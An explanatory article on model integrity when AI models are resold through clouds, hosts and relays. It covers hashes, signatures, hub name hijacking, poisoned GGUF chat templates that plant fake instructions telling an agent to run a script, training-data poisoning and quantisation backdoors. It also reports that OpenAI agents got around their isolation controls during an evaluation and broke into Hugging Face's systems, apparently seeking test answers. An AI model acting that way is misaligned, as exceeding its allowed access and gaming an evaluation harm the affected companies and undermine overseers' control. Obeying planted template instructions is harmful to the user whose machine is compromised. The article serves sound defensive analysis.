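# Model integrity when AI systems are sold through cloud resellers and hosting platforms

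## How does a third-party model reach a customer, and what does integrity mean on the way?

Many organisations that use a large language model buy it from a company that did not build it. The seller may be a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, a host that runs openly published models, or a service that passes requests along to another company. Model integrity here means that the customer gets the model it asked for, as the developer released it, and the answers that model produced, with no unauthorised change to either on the way. Computer security has had good tools for checking files for decades, but the customer can rarely use them because it usually receives only the model's text. Text from a weaker model, or from the right model with an altered instruction, can look ordinary.

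### Files, requests and hashes

A language model is a set of files. The largest hold the weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that largely determine how the model behaves. Smaller files hold the configuration (the shape of the network), the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on), the chat template (which lays out a conversation in the format the model learned) and sometimes code. Together, these files make up the model artifact. Running the artifact to get an answer is called inference. The serving stack is everything around the weights that also shapes the answer: the inference software, the hardware, the numerical precision, the settings, any filters, and the routing of requests.

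Customers interact with a hosted model almost entirely through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests between programs. The customer's program sends the prompt and a model ID, a short name such as "claude-sonnet-5-5", and receives text back, often with the model's name attached. That name is weak evidence of which model produced the text. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a paper on testing hosted models from outside, treats the model names in such services as claims without cryptographic evidence.

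Cryptography does offer evidence of integrity for files. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that anyone can compute from a piece of data, and in practice it changes completely if any bit of the data changes. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, "hello" gives a value beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. The same is true of a weights file of several hundred gigabytes, so two companies can confirm that they hold the same file by comparing 64-character hashes.

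However, a hash doesn't show who produced it. An attacker who can replace a file can often replace the hash published beside it, so that the two still match. A signature addresses this because the developer computes it from the data using a private key that only the developer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. The checker still has to get the right public key from a trustworthy source, but that is a smaller and more manageable problem.

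### The routes from developer to customer

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of AI agents that employees run without permission, catalogues the ways a program can reach a model. Canale and Soulis observe that most agents and programming kits let the user switch between these routes by changing a single environment variable, in effect one line of configuration. The routes look nearly identical to the customer's software, but they differ a great deal in who handles the model and who handles the answer.

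The shortest route is the developer's own service. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral all sell access to their models through their own APIs, so a customer who doubts an answer has one company to ask.

Claude Platform on AWS places Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, between customers and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, but doesn't give AWS the model. Under the arrangement AWS (2026) announced in May, customers log in with AWS credentials and pay on their AWS bill, while Anthropic operates the service. In its user guide, AWS calls this a "commercial integration for billing and access". Requests still go to an Amazon web address, where a gateway obtains an identity token and forwards it to Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* page. For workspaces created since September 18, 2026, inference also runs on Amazon's infrastructure, under Anthropic's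 management. The two companies describe AWS's role differently. Anthropic says AWS processes billing and identity data, while AWS lists both companies as data processors.

The invoice for Amazon Bedrock looks much the same, but AWS, rather than the developer, runs the serving stack that contains the developer's model. AWS alone processes the data.

- New models and features typically reach Claude Platform on AWS on the day Anthropic releases them. On Bedrock they follow Amazon's release schedule, so on a given day the two services may not offer the same things.
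- Anthropic manages usage limits on Claude Platform on AWS, and AWS manages them on Bedrock. The two services also write their model IDs differently.
- Bedrock falls within AWS's compliance programmes and audit reports. AWS warns that Claude Platform on AWS does not, and that customers must do their own due diligence on it.

The audit point matters most for integrity. A customer who buys through Bedrock can look to AWS's reports for an outside auditor's view of the company running the model. Those reports don't cover the operator of the other product, which is a different company.

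Customers therefore can't reliably tell who runs a model from which cloud bills them. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that on Microsoft's Azure, Microsoft operates inference for OpenAI's models, while Anthropic operates it for Claude, which Microsoft sells through its Foundry service. Anthropic also names itself as the operator in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Resale by clouds is more than a niche business. OpenAI (2026) wrote on December 1 that its models, which had been on Bedrock for less than six months, had grown faster there than any other provider's.

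Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Groq, Together AI and Fireworks AI are among the companies that sell inference on such models. According to *Ventor-QTest*, organisations rent large open models instead of running them because the hardware is expensive. Renting moves the model outside the publisher's trusted environment. The host may never have dealt with the developer, and it chooses the files, precision and software itself.

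A relay forwards each request to an upstream service it chooses and returns the response, without running a model itself. OpenRouter resells hundreds of models this way through one API. Cloudflare and Portkey offer hosted gateways, and LiteLLM is software that lets a company run its own. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why encryption offers limited protection. The customer's connection to the relay and the relay's connection to the upstream service are encrypted separately, so the relay decrypts the request and holds it as plain text in between. It can rewrite the instructions, pick another model or edit the answer, and the customer usually cannot see what went upstream. Some of this is legitimate, such as converting between API formats, reusing stored responses, or falling back on a second model when the customer has agreed to that. Relays need the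 ability to alter exchanges to do this work, so good and bad relays differ in how they use it.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow APIs" for third-party services that sell indirect access to proprietary models, including in regions where the developer does not allow it. To fit the definition, the seller must also issue its own credentials or credits and not publicly document its upstream route. This excludes Azure's OpenAI service, gateways that forward the user's own key, and OpenRouter, which discloses its routing. Zhang and colleagues audited several shadow APIs and found that their answers often differed from the official ones. The undisclosed route would be a problem even if every answer had matched, because a customer who does not know which company supplies the reseller does not know whose records to ask for.

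| Route | Who holds the weights | Who runs the serving stack | Who can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; in principle AWS, at the gateway |
| Amazon Bedrock | Developer, and AWS in its own copy | AWS | AWS |
| Host of open weights | Anyone who downloads them, including the host | Host | Host |
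| Relay | The upstream service | The upstream service, with the relay choosing the route | Relay, and every party upstream |
| Shadow API | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The reseller, and any party behind it |

A request can also pass through more than one intermediary. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* includes a customer quote from an engineer at OpenRouter. A customer's request may therefore go to OpenRouter, then to an AWS gateway, and then to Anthropic, with each company seeing its own part of the route.

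### The Bedrock handover

Bedrock is the clearest case of a developer handing its most valuable files to another company and then being unable to see what happens to them. AWS describes the procedure in *Data protection*, part of its Bedrock documentation. In each geographical Region where Bedrock operates, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" per model provider, an isolated part of its cloud that the Bedrock service team owns and runs. After the developer delivers a model, AWS deep-copies the developer's inference and training software into those accounts. A deep copy usually means a duplicate of the contents with no pointer to the original, so changes the developer makes to its own version don't reach AWS's copy until it delivers again. AWS mentions only software here, but the weights must be copied too, since inference cannot run without them.

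One delivery of a model can lead to many installed copies. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists 27 Regions from which customers can call Claude through Bedrock's newer interface, and a customer who uses the global endpoint lets AWS choose where each request runs.

Developers have no access to the deployment accounts. AWS presents this as a protection for customers, because it means developers cannot read the logs, prompts or answers. Anthropic likewise tells customers that its personnel have no access to the inference infrastructure. This restriction may be the whole reason a hospital or bank buys through Bedrock.

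But it also makes integrity harder for Anthropic to verify. Anthropic cannot compare the files on Amazon's servers with the files it delivered, inspect the settings of the serving software, or read a log of which version answered which request. If someone at AWS deployed an outdated version in one Region, AWS would have to notice the mistake itself. Anthropic relies on AWS's records for assurance, and the customer relies on the same records less directly. Anthropic can still do what any other customer can, which is to send the model test questions and study the answers.

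For a few days in June 2026, customers who wanted to use two new Claude models on Amazon Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days and could have people review it. Its stated reason was to detect attacks and misuse, but the data would also have shown Anthropic what its models were producing on AWS's machines. Customers objected that they had chosen Bedrock because data never left AWS. AWS now reviews the data itself, inside its own boundary, and shares no content with model providers, according to its *Data retention* page, so Anthropic can no longer see what its models produce there. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* likewise states that data retained through Bedrock stays with AWS, while data retained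 through Claude Platform on AWS goes to Anthropic.

*Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes the technical controls AWS uses in the inference engine behind Bedrock's newer interface. No AWS operator can sign in to the machines. AWS must sign and verify every update to the inference software before it goes live, and the components that handle weights produce signed hardware measurements of what they have loaded. These controls should prevent many accidents and stop most rogue employees, but AWS designs them, runs them and reports on them itself. A signature check on an update shows only that an authorised person approved the code. AWS does not address in the post whether the approved code and weights match what the developer delivered, and it does not offer customers the measurements.

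AWS makes these statements about calls to Mantle endpoints, which do not offer Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic directs customers of that model to a separate endpoint called bedrock-runtime, and they would have to ask AWS which of the protections apply there.

### Integrity and its neighbours

Security writers define "integrity" more or less broadly. The *integrity* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a definition from US law, which covers guarding against improper modification or destruction and includes authenticity. For models, it is useful to distinguish four properties, because different tools secure them and a route to the customer can have one without the others.

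Integrity in the narrow sense means that the data has not changed since some reference point, which a matching hash shows. Authenticity means that the data comes from its stated source. InterPARES Trust, an archival research project, reproduces NIST's description of it as "the property of being genuine and being able to be verified and trusted". If a stranger uploads a doctored model under a well-known developer's name and a customer downloads it unaltered, the download has integrity in the narrow sense but is not authentic. Only a signature, or some other link to the real developer, would reveal the fake.

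Provenance is a traceable history of who made the files, who converted or copied them, and when. It is useful when strict integrity has been lost for a good reason. For example, a host that stores an open model at lower precision to save memory has changed the weights, so the developer's hash will no longer match. The customer can still learn what it is getting from an accurate record of the conversion. Zhang and colleagues coin the phrase "model provenance integrity" for the match between the model a service advertises and the system that actually answers, which is close to what most customers care about.

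Confidentiality means keeping data secret. People often mistake it for integrity because encryption sounds like protection against everything. Open weights aren't confidential but can have excellent integrity, and a relay can keep a conversation private from outsiders while rewriting much of it. With closed models, confidentiality makes integrity harder for customers to check. A platform could publish the hash of a secret weights file without revealing the weights, because the file can't be reconstructed from its hash. But customers would have no file to compare with the hash.

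A model can also be compromised before delivery begins. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour, and they include tampering with the training data. They judge poisoned training data to be an attacker's main way in and give other routes lower priority. If they are right, checks on delivery address the smaller part of the danger, because a model poisoned during training and then delivered unchanged passes all of them. However, they are concerned with sabotage of the most advanced systems by states, insiders and similar attackers. A customer of a cut-price relay has more ordinary worries, and those do arise during delivery.

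### Arrival, loading and answer

Whether a customer gets the real model depends on three links in a chain, each of which can fail while the others hold.

The arrival link is whether the right files reached the platform, and the tools for checking this are mature. The developer lists every file in the artifact with its hash, signs the list, and sends it with the files. The platform then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. The files don't change during the check, which is needed once per delivery. Anyone who downloads open weights can repeat the check, but for closed weights only the developer and the platform can, so everyone else has to be told the result.

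Integrity at the loading step means that the machine answering the customer has loaded those files. A platform can store a correct copy while one cluster still runs last month's version, a compressed version, or the right weights with the wrong chat template. Hashing the stored files doesn't verify what is in memory. The platform can hash files again as each server loads them and log the results, but outsiders have to trust that log unless special hardware signs a statement of what it loaded.

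The answer link concerns whether this text came from the loaded model in response to this request, with neither the request nor the text altered. Hashes are much less useful here, because checking a hash requires an expected value, and nobody has one for a newly generated answer. A provider can instead sign the request and the answer together as the answer leaves its system. *AEX* (2026) proposes attaching this kind of evidence to existing APIs. If the model's operator signs, a relay further along cannot change the text without invalidating the signature, but if the relay signs, the customer learns only that the relay sent that text.

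When a developer serves a model through its own API, all three links are within one company. With Bedrock, arrival involves two companies, and AWS handles loading and the answer. A host of open weights can verify arrival against public files, but its customers have to trust that it did so and that it loaded what it verified. A relay depends on its upstream service for arrival and loading, and adds itself to the answer link. Wu and colleagues point out that when several intermediaries handle the same request, the customer may be able to tell that something went wrong but not which intermediary caused it.

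## How can model files be swapped or altered before a platform serves them?

A platform can easily check that it received the right files when the developer delivers them directly with a signed list of hashes. But developers who publish models openly usually upload the files to a hub, a public website where anyone can store models. Platforms, companies and hobbyists download them from there. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held about 3.27 million public model repositories in late November 2026. A repository is a folder with a recorded history of changes, and each saved state in that history, called a commit, has its own identifier.

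An attacker can swap or alter a model between the developer's upload and the platform's copy by taking over the model's name, editing the repository, publishing an altered conversion or breaking into the hub. An attacker can also corrupt the model during training, in which case the files don't need to be altered after upload.

### Names that change owner

Hugging Face identifies each model by an account name followed by a model name, and software uses that pair to download the model. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then create a model under the old model name, and every program that still uses that pair of names will download the new owner's files. Unit 42 calls this Model Namespace Reuse.

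After an account is deleted, programs that request its models get an error until somebody re-registers the name, so an attentive engineer may notice. An attack is harder to spot if the models were first transferred to another account. For example, when one company buys another and moves the acquired company's models to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing software keeps working. The redirect still works if the buyer later deletes the old account, but an attacker can then register the old name and break it. Requests then go to the attacker's files without interruption.

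Unit 42 showed that the problem reached two large cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI has a catalogue from which customers can deploy Hugging Face models in a few steps. A green check mark means that Google has verified that a model can be deployed, but not who supplied its files. The researchers found several verified models whose authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with code that would connect back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the catalogue entry, it fetched their model, which gave them access to the environment running it, a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

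The same method worked against Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent. The researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint serving the model, which gave them initial access to the user's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code from the repositories after both demonstrations. An attacker trying to stay hidden could instead have uploaded a working model with slightly different behaviour, and a lookup by name would still have retrieved it.

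Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which blocks deployment. This fixes most of the problem, but the scans may miss a name that an attacker re-registers between them. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describes no fix by either.

Microsoft has since introduced another catalogue of Hugging Face models. Hugging Face (2026) wrote in July that the catalogue's weights are "pre-staged in Azure" and that the catalogue is refreshed weekly. A stored copy is safer than a fresh download at each deployment, because the deployment doesn't depend on who owns the model's name that day. The weekly refresh still needs protection if it finds models by name.

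Catalogues also copy from each other. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science, offers thousands of models that originated on Hugging Face, and Unit 42 found reusable names among them. A customer could receive a hijacked model without ever using Hugging Face. Unit 42 also found the same weakness in thousands of open-source projects.

Their main advice is to request a model by specific commit as well as by name, and to keep a checked copy in storage the organisation controls. Git, the version-control system behind these repositories, computes a commit's identifier from the files and their history. A new owner can't in practice make different files produce the old identifier, so a request for that commit fails instead of downloading the wrong model.

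### The same name, different files

A model's name can also mislead when the account still has the same owner. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan for the security project Malspark that covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26. The scan found five malicious repositories, which had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. All five held models in GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file and is popular with people who run models on their own computers.

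Three of the repositories, from an account called timdedid, had chat templates with a hidden condition. When a user's message included a certain common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The weights did not need to change, because the template alters the model's input.

The other two came from an account called Mir2k and carried a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The attacker had placed it after the model data, in a part of the file that the software for running such models ignores, so the models worked normally. Their templates included an instruction to open every answer with a command. If the user ran that command, it unpacked the trojan from the model file and started it.

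But those templates were clean at first. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Mir2k uploaded the files on November 22 and 24 and swapped the templates on November 26. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to these two repositories and notes that copies from before the swap contain the trojan but not the trigger. Two people who downloaded the same model three days apart could therefore have received different files.

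A model's name does not identify a specific version of its files. A company might have read the template on November 25, found nothing wrong, approved the model by name and let its servers fetch it the following week. It would then have deployed a file it had never examined. Checking the file against a hash recorded at approval would have revealed the swap, because a GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, and changing either changes the hash.

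The hash would not have helped with the first download, though. The trojan was already in the file on the day of upload, so a company recording the hash then would have pinned an infected file. KIberblick advises readers that a hash shows that a file hasn't changed, not that it is harmless. Somebody still has to inspect the version before pinning it.

Hashes were more useful in the clean-up. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but KIberblick found one of the files on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it was listed under a different model name and had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file by comparing SHA-256 hashes, without having to download the model.

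### How common is this?

Five repositories out of 3,273,389 is about one in 650,000, a very low rate, which suggests that model hubs are not full of malware. The number of victims is also smaller than the headline of Düzgün's article suggests. As Düzgün acknowledges in the text, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Downloading the file was also not enough to infect a computer, because the user had to run the command or have given an agent permission to run commands. Nobody knows how many machines the attackers reached.

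All five repositories also advertised "uncensored" or similarly modified models from accounts with no evident link to the original developer. A platform that takes files only from the developer's own account would have avoided all five.

However, the scan measured only what was online on one day. On November 24, two days before the scan, the security company JFrog found an account publishing fake models whose files stole login credentials. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). JFrog found no real victim. Because malicious models can be removed this quickly, a one-day count understates how often people try to publish them.

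A scan of templates and stray data also can't find a backdoor that someone has trained into the weights. In a per-repository rate, an obscure upload counts as much as a model that thousands of companies use. The figure is good evidence that a randomly chosen repository is unlikely to contain this sort of malware, but much weaker evidence about the risk to a popular model that a capable attacker has targeted.

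### Files that run code and files that hold numbers

Altered weights can make a model give bad answers, but they can't by themselves take over the computer that loads them. Some model formats also allow a file to run code when it is loaded. One is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call other functions, so loading one from a stranger can mean running the stranger's program.

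Code that runs during loading is worse for a platform than receiving one bad model. It might alter the weights in memory after the hash check has passed, and the stored file would still match its hash. It might also tamper with other models on the same server.

Pickle is still in use, although safer formats have existed for years. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on scanning pickle files, examined recently created, popular repositories on Hugging Face and found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 (9.3%) of them. Hugging Face's scanner had valid results for 8,859 of these files and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The "caution" label, which applies to about a third of the scanned files, leaves the downloader to decide whether to use the file.

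The safetensors format was designed to avoid this problem. A file contains a header that describes the tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the weights, followed by the tensors themselves. The loader rejects a file unless the tensors declared in the header fill the rest of it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the end. By contrast, programs that load GGUF files, such as llama.cpp, read the parts of the file that the header points to and ignore the rest, which is how Mir2k's trojan went unnoticed.

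ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners raised an alert on the live Mir2k files. KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, reports that the platform's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB, and the weights of a large model easily exceed that.

Storing the weights in a safe format doesn't protect the rest of the model artifact. A safetensors model also comes with a chat template, usually in a separate file. The template is a small program, though many runtimes execute it in a restricted engine that blocks access to the operating system. Even without escaping that engine, a poisoned template on a hosted service could add the attacker's instructions to every customer's request, and customers couldn't see the text the model received.

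Pillar Security, a company that described template attacks in July 2025, argues that they are easy to detect in principle. A template is readable text that behaves the same way every time, so a person can find the added condition by reading it. But few organisations review templates as they would review code.

Configuration files can also be dangerous. In the JFrog case, the configuration directed the loading software to Python files written by the attacker. If a user had allowed the repository to run its own code, those files would have run before the software read any weights. One of the fake models had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. A platform that hashes only the largest files in a repository would miss this kind of attack, so the list of hashes has to cover every file.

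### Conversions and copies

A developer may publish a model in one format while most people want it in another. Volunteers then convert it, and often quantise it too, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. Pillar Security counted more than 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 88% were in the GGUF format, and third parties had redistributed many of them.

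Even an honest conversion produces a file that doesn't match the developer's hash. If the converter publishes a new hash, a downloader can use it to check that the file is the one the converter made, but not what the converter changed. The converter might have changed only the precision, or might also have retrained the model or edited its template, and the file would have a familiar name either way.

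A plain re-upload is easier to check because it doesn't change the bytes. Anyone can compare the copy with the developer's original if the original is still available and they know where to find it. The repository's name doesn't reliably show where a model came from. KIberblick points out that a repository can carry the name of a well-known model without the model's maker being involved. Mir2k had created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected to be released, including "Qwen4-27B", which would have fitted the next generation of Alibaba's Qwen models.

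Converting a model in good faith can bring out malicious behaviour that the original didn't show. The paper *Mind the Gap* describes an attack through GGUF quantisation, which lowers the precision of a model's weights and so introduces small rounding errors. The attacker trains the model to behave well at full precision but to shift towards the behaviour the attacker wants when its weights are rounded. The researchers tested three language models and nine GGUF data types. They report differences between the full-precision and quantised versions of 88.7% for writing insecure code, 85.0% for inserting chosen content and 30.1% for refusing harmless requests.

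In this attack, the person who converts the model may be innocent. A platform could test the original model, verify its hash, convert it with standard software and still end up serving a harmful model. The attacker must have shaped the original weights, so the risk is greatest with models that strangers have modified and remote with models that come straight from a trustworthy developer.

The practical response is for the platform to convert the developer's files itself and then test the version it will serve. It also needs to record which files it converted, because otherwise it would have to rely on the memory of whoever ran the conversion to trace the served model back to the developer.

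### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Comparing a download with the hash shown on a hub won't reveal a swap if someone has broken into the hub and replaced both the file and the hash. In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face's production systems, though there is no sign that it altered any hosted model.

The intruder was a group of AI agents. OpenAI has reported that, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face's systems while trying to solve the tasks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (applications that users host on the site). The company also said it had verified that its container images and published packages, the software it distributes itself, were clean.

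Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. According to its summary, which Schneier on Security quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets apparently connected to the evaluation's challenges and solutions. The company said that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

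noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the agents obtained write access to source-control repositories, where Hugging Face keeps its own software. The company found no unauthorised commits there, and its published images and packages matched their expected digests. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly points out that the absence of an unauthorised package does not mean the agents lacked the access to attempt one.

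Hugging Face's July 16 statement is also firmer about the company's own software than about its users' models. The company said it had "verified" the images and packages, but for hosted models it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. It did not describe comparing millions of model files with known hashes. The agents were apparently looking for test answers, so a hidden campaign to alter models is unlikely. Still, the assurance comes mainly from the company that was attacked. Outside specialists assisted its investigation, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* identified no public findings from them by August 16.

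Users who had recorded a model's hashes before July 9, when the campaign began, could check for replaced files by downloading the same version again and comparing the hashes. A signature from the developer would also have exposed a replaced file. Users who had kept only the model's name had to rely on what Hugging Face told them.

### Changes made before release

The changes described so far happen after the developer has finished the model, but an attacker can also interfere earlier by adding harmful examples to the training data, which is called poisoning. Much of a language model's training text comes from the public web, where an attacker can publish pages and hope that a developer collects them. Poisoning can create a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt.

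Researchers had generally assumed that to poison a model, an attacker must control a fixed percentage of its training data. That would make large models harder to poison, since they train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights).

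Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers measured success with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 indicated clear damage.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. It did not work with 100 documents. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

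Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that shapes how a model responds to users. They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present.

The results undermine the idea that the sheer volume of training data dilutes an attack until it is harmless, but they don't show that 250 web pages would be enough to corrupt a leading commercial model. Producing gibberish is a crude effect, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

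A model poisoned during training still has a valid hash, because the developer computes the hash from the finished weights, which are already poisoned. The developer's signature is genuine, and the platform's comparison succeeds because every server loads exactly the files that the developer released. Routine tests are also likely to pass, because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

A platform depends on the developer to control the training data and look for backdoors before release, because checking deliveries more carefully won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model. If someone later discovers the backdoor, a platform that recorded the hash of every deployed version can find each server that ran the poisoned one and tell the customers who received its answers.

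## Why can the same weights behave differently on different platforms?

A platform can load exactly the files a developer released and still give worse answers than the developer does. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran open models on five inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate text. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same. One small reasoning model solved 78.47% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference software and 61.87% on Ollama, an engine popular for running models on personal computers.

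### From the prompt to the answer

Two platforms with identical weights can differ at any of the following steps. An engine first formats the conversation with the chat template, and the tokenizer splits the result into tokens, which are short pieces of text. The engine then uses the weights to compute a score for every possible next token. It turns the scores into probabilities, chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Other software may filter the answer before the customer sees it.

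Pape and colleagues traced much of Ollama's shortfall to two defaults. Ollama added a start-of-text token to every prompt, although the researchers had formatted the prompts themselves and turned on the option to send them raw. Removing that token raised the score by 7.35 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. Mathematical solutions have to reuse numbers and symbols, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points.

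Ollama was also running a copy of the weights converted to the GGUF format. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026), a similar comparison of engines, warns that Ollama's results mix the effects of the software with those of the conversion. The conversion can't explain much of the gap here, because another engine, llama.cpp, used the same format and scored 78.24%. But a gap this large isn't typical. With a bigger model, Qwen3 30B, the best and worst engines were 0.09 points apart on the same problems.

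Customers can usually choose some sampling settings, and the host's defaults apply to the rest. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At zero, the engine always picks the most probable token. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.99.

The host usually chooses the precision, and a quantised model can keep its original name, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's chatbot comparison site, reports that some hosts, notably ones reached through OpenRouter, may serve versions at 8 bits or lower without clearly disclosing it. The site's operators also couldn't tell whether a closed model's answer came from the model alone or whether the provider had added filters, routing or other processing.

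However, unusual answers don't prove that a host has lowered the model's precision. *DiFR* (2025) measured how closely several hosts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B matched a reference copy. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged most, but a harmless difference in tokenizer or chat template can raise the divergence score just as heavy quantisation can.

Hosts also set different limits on the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that these limits differed between hosts of the same open models in late 2025, so a long document that fits on one host may not fit on another. Some hosts also sent a success code with an empty body when a request failed, so the customer's software couldn't tell the failure from an empty answer. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that routes requests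 between hosts, which gives them an interest in finding differences, but anyone can easily check a context limit.

### How rounding can change a word

Computers store scores with a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a model picks whichever of "safe" and "unsafe" scores higher. "Unsafe" scores 10.1, and the score for "safe" is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04. If the computer starts with 10.0 and adds the contributions one at a time, it rounds back to 10.0 each time, and the model picks "unsafe". If it adds the four contributions together first, it gets 0.16, which brings the total to 10.2 after rounding, and the model picks "safe".

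- If the computer starts with 10.0, the first addition gives 10.04, which it rounds back to 10.0. The same thing happens three more times, so "safe" finishes on 10.0 and loses.
- If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.16. Adding 10.0 gives 10.16, which it rounds to 10.2, so "safe" wins.

With only these two candidates, the probability of "safe" is 47.5% in the first case and 52.5% in the second. Real engines usually keep more digits in their running totals, so their errors are smaller. But a model with billions of weights needs billions of additions for each token, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one ranks higher. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer may change too.

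Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor divides up the additions. A customer's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines, an AI company, identifies varying batch size as the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. According to *The Unseen Variable*, the company requested 1,000 answers to one prompt from a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different ones. When it used software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 were identical.

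*The Integer Alibi* (2026) summarises research showing that the number and type of processors also change answers at temperature zero. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that replacing only the code that relates tokens to one another, in the same engine, changed the text on 39 to 55% of prompts.

Different text isn't necessarily worse, since Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimisation that consistently helped or harmed the models. Two honest platforms will often give different answers to the same prompt, so a mismatch is poor evidence of tampering. The engine can also affect safety. On one model, the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. The results of a developer's safety tests on its own servers may therefore not hold on another company's.

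### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, is the most detailed public account of serving faults at a large developer. Anthropic was serving Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on three kinds of chip, when three bugs overlapped in August and early September.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Routing was "sticky", so if a customer's first request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's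 programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

The second bug began on August 25 with a misconfiguration of servers running on TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Users who wrote in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, or obvious syntax errors in code. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

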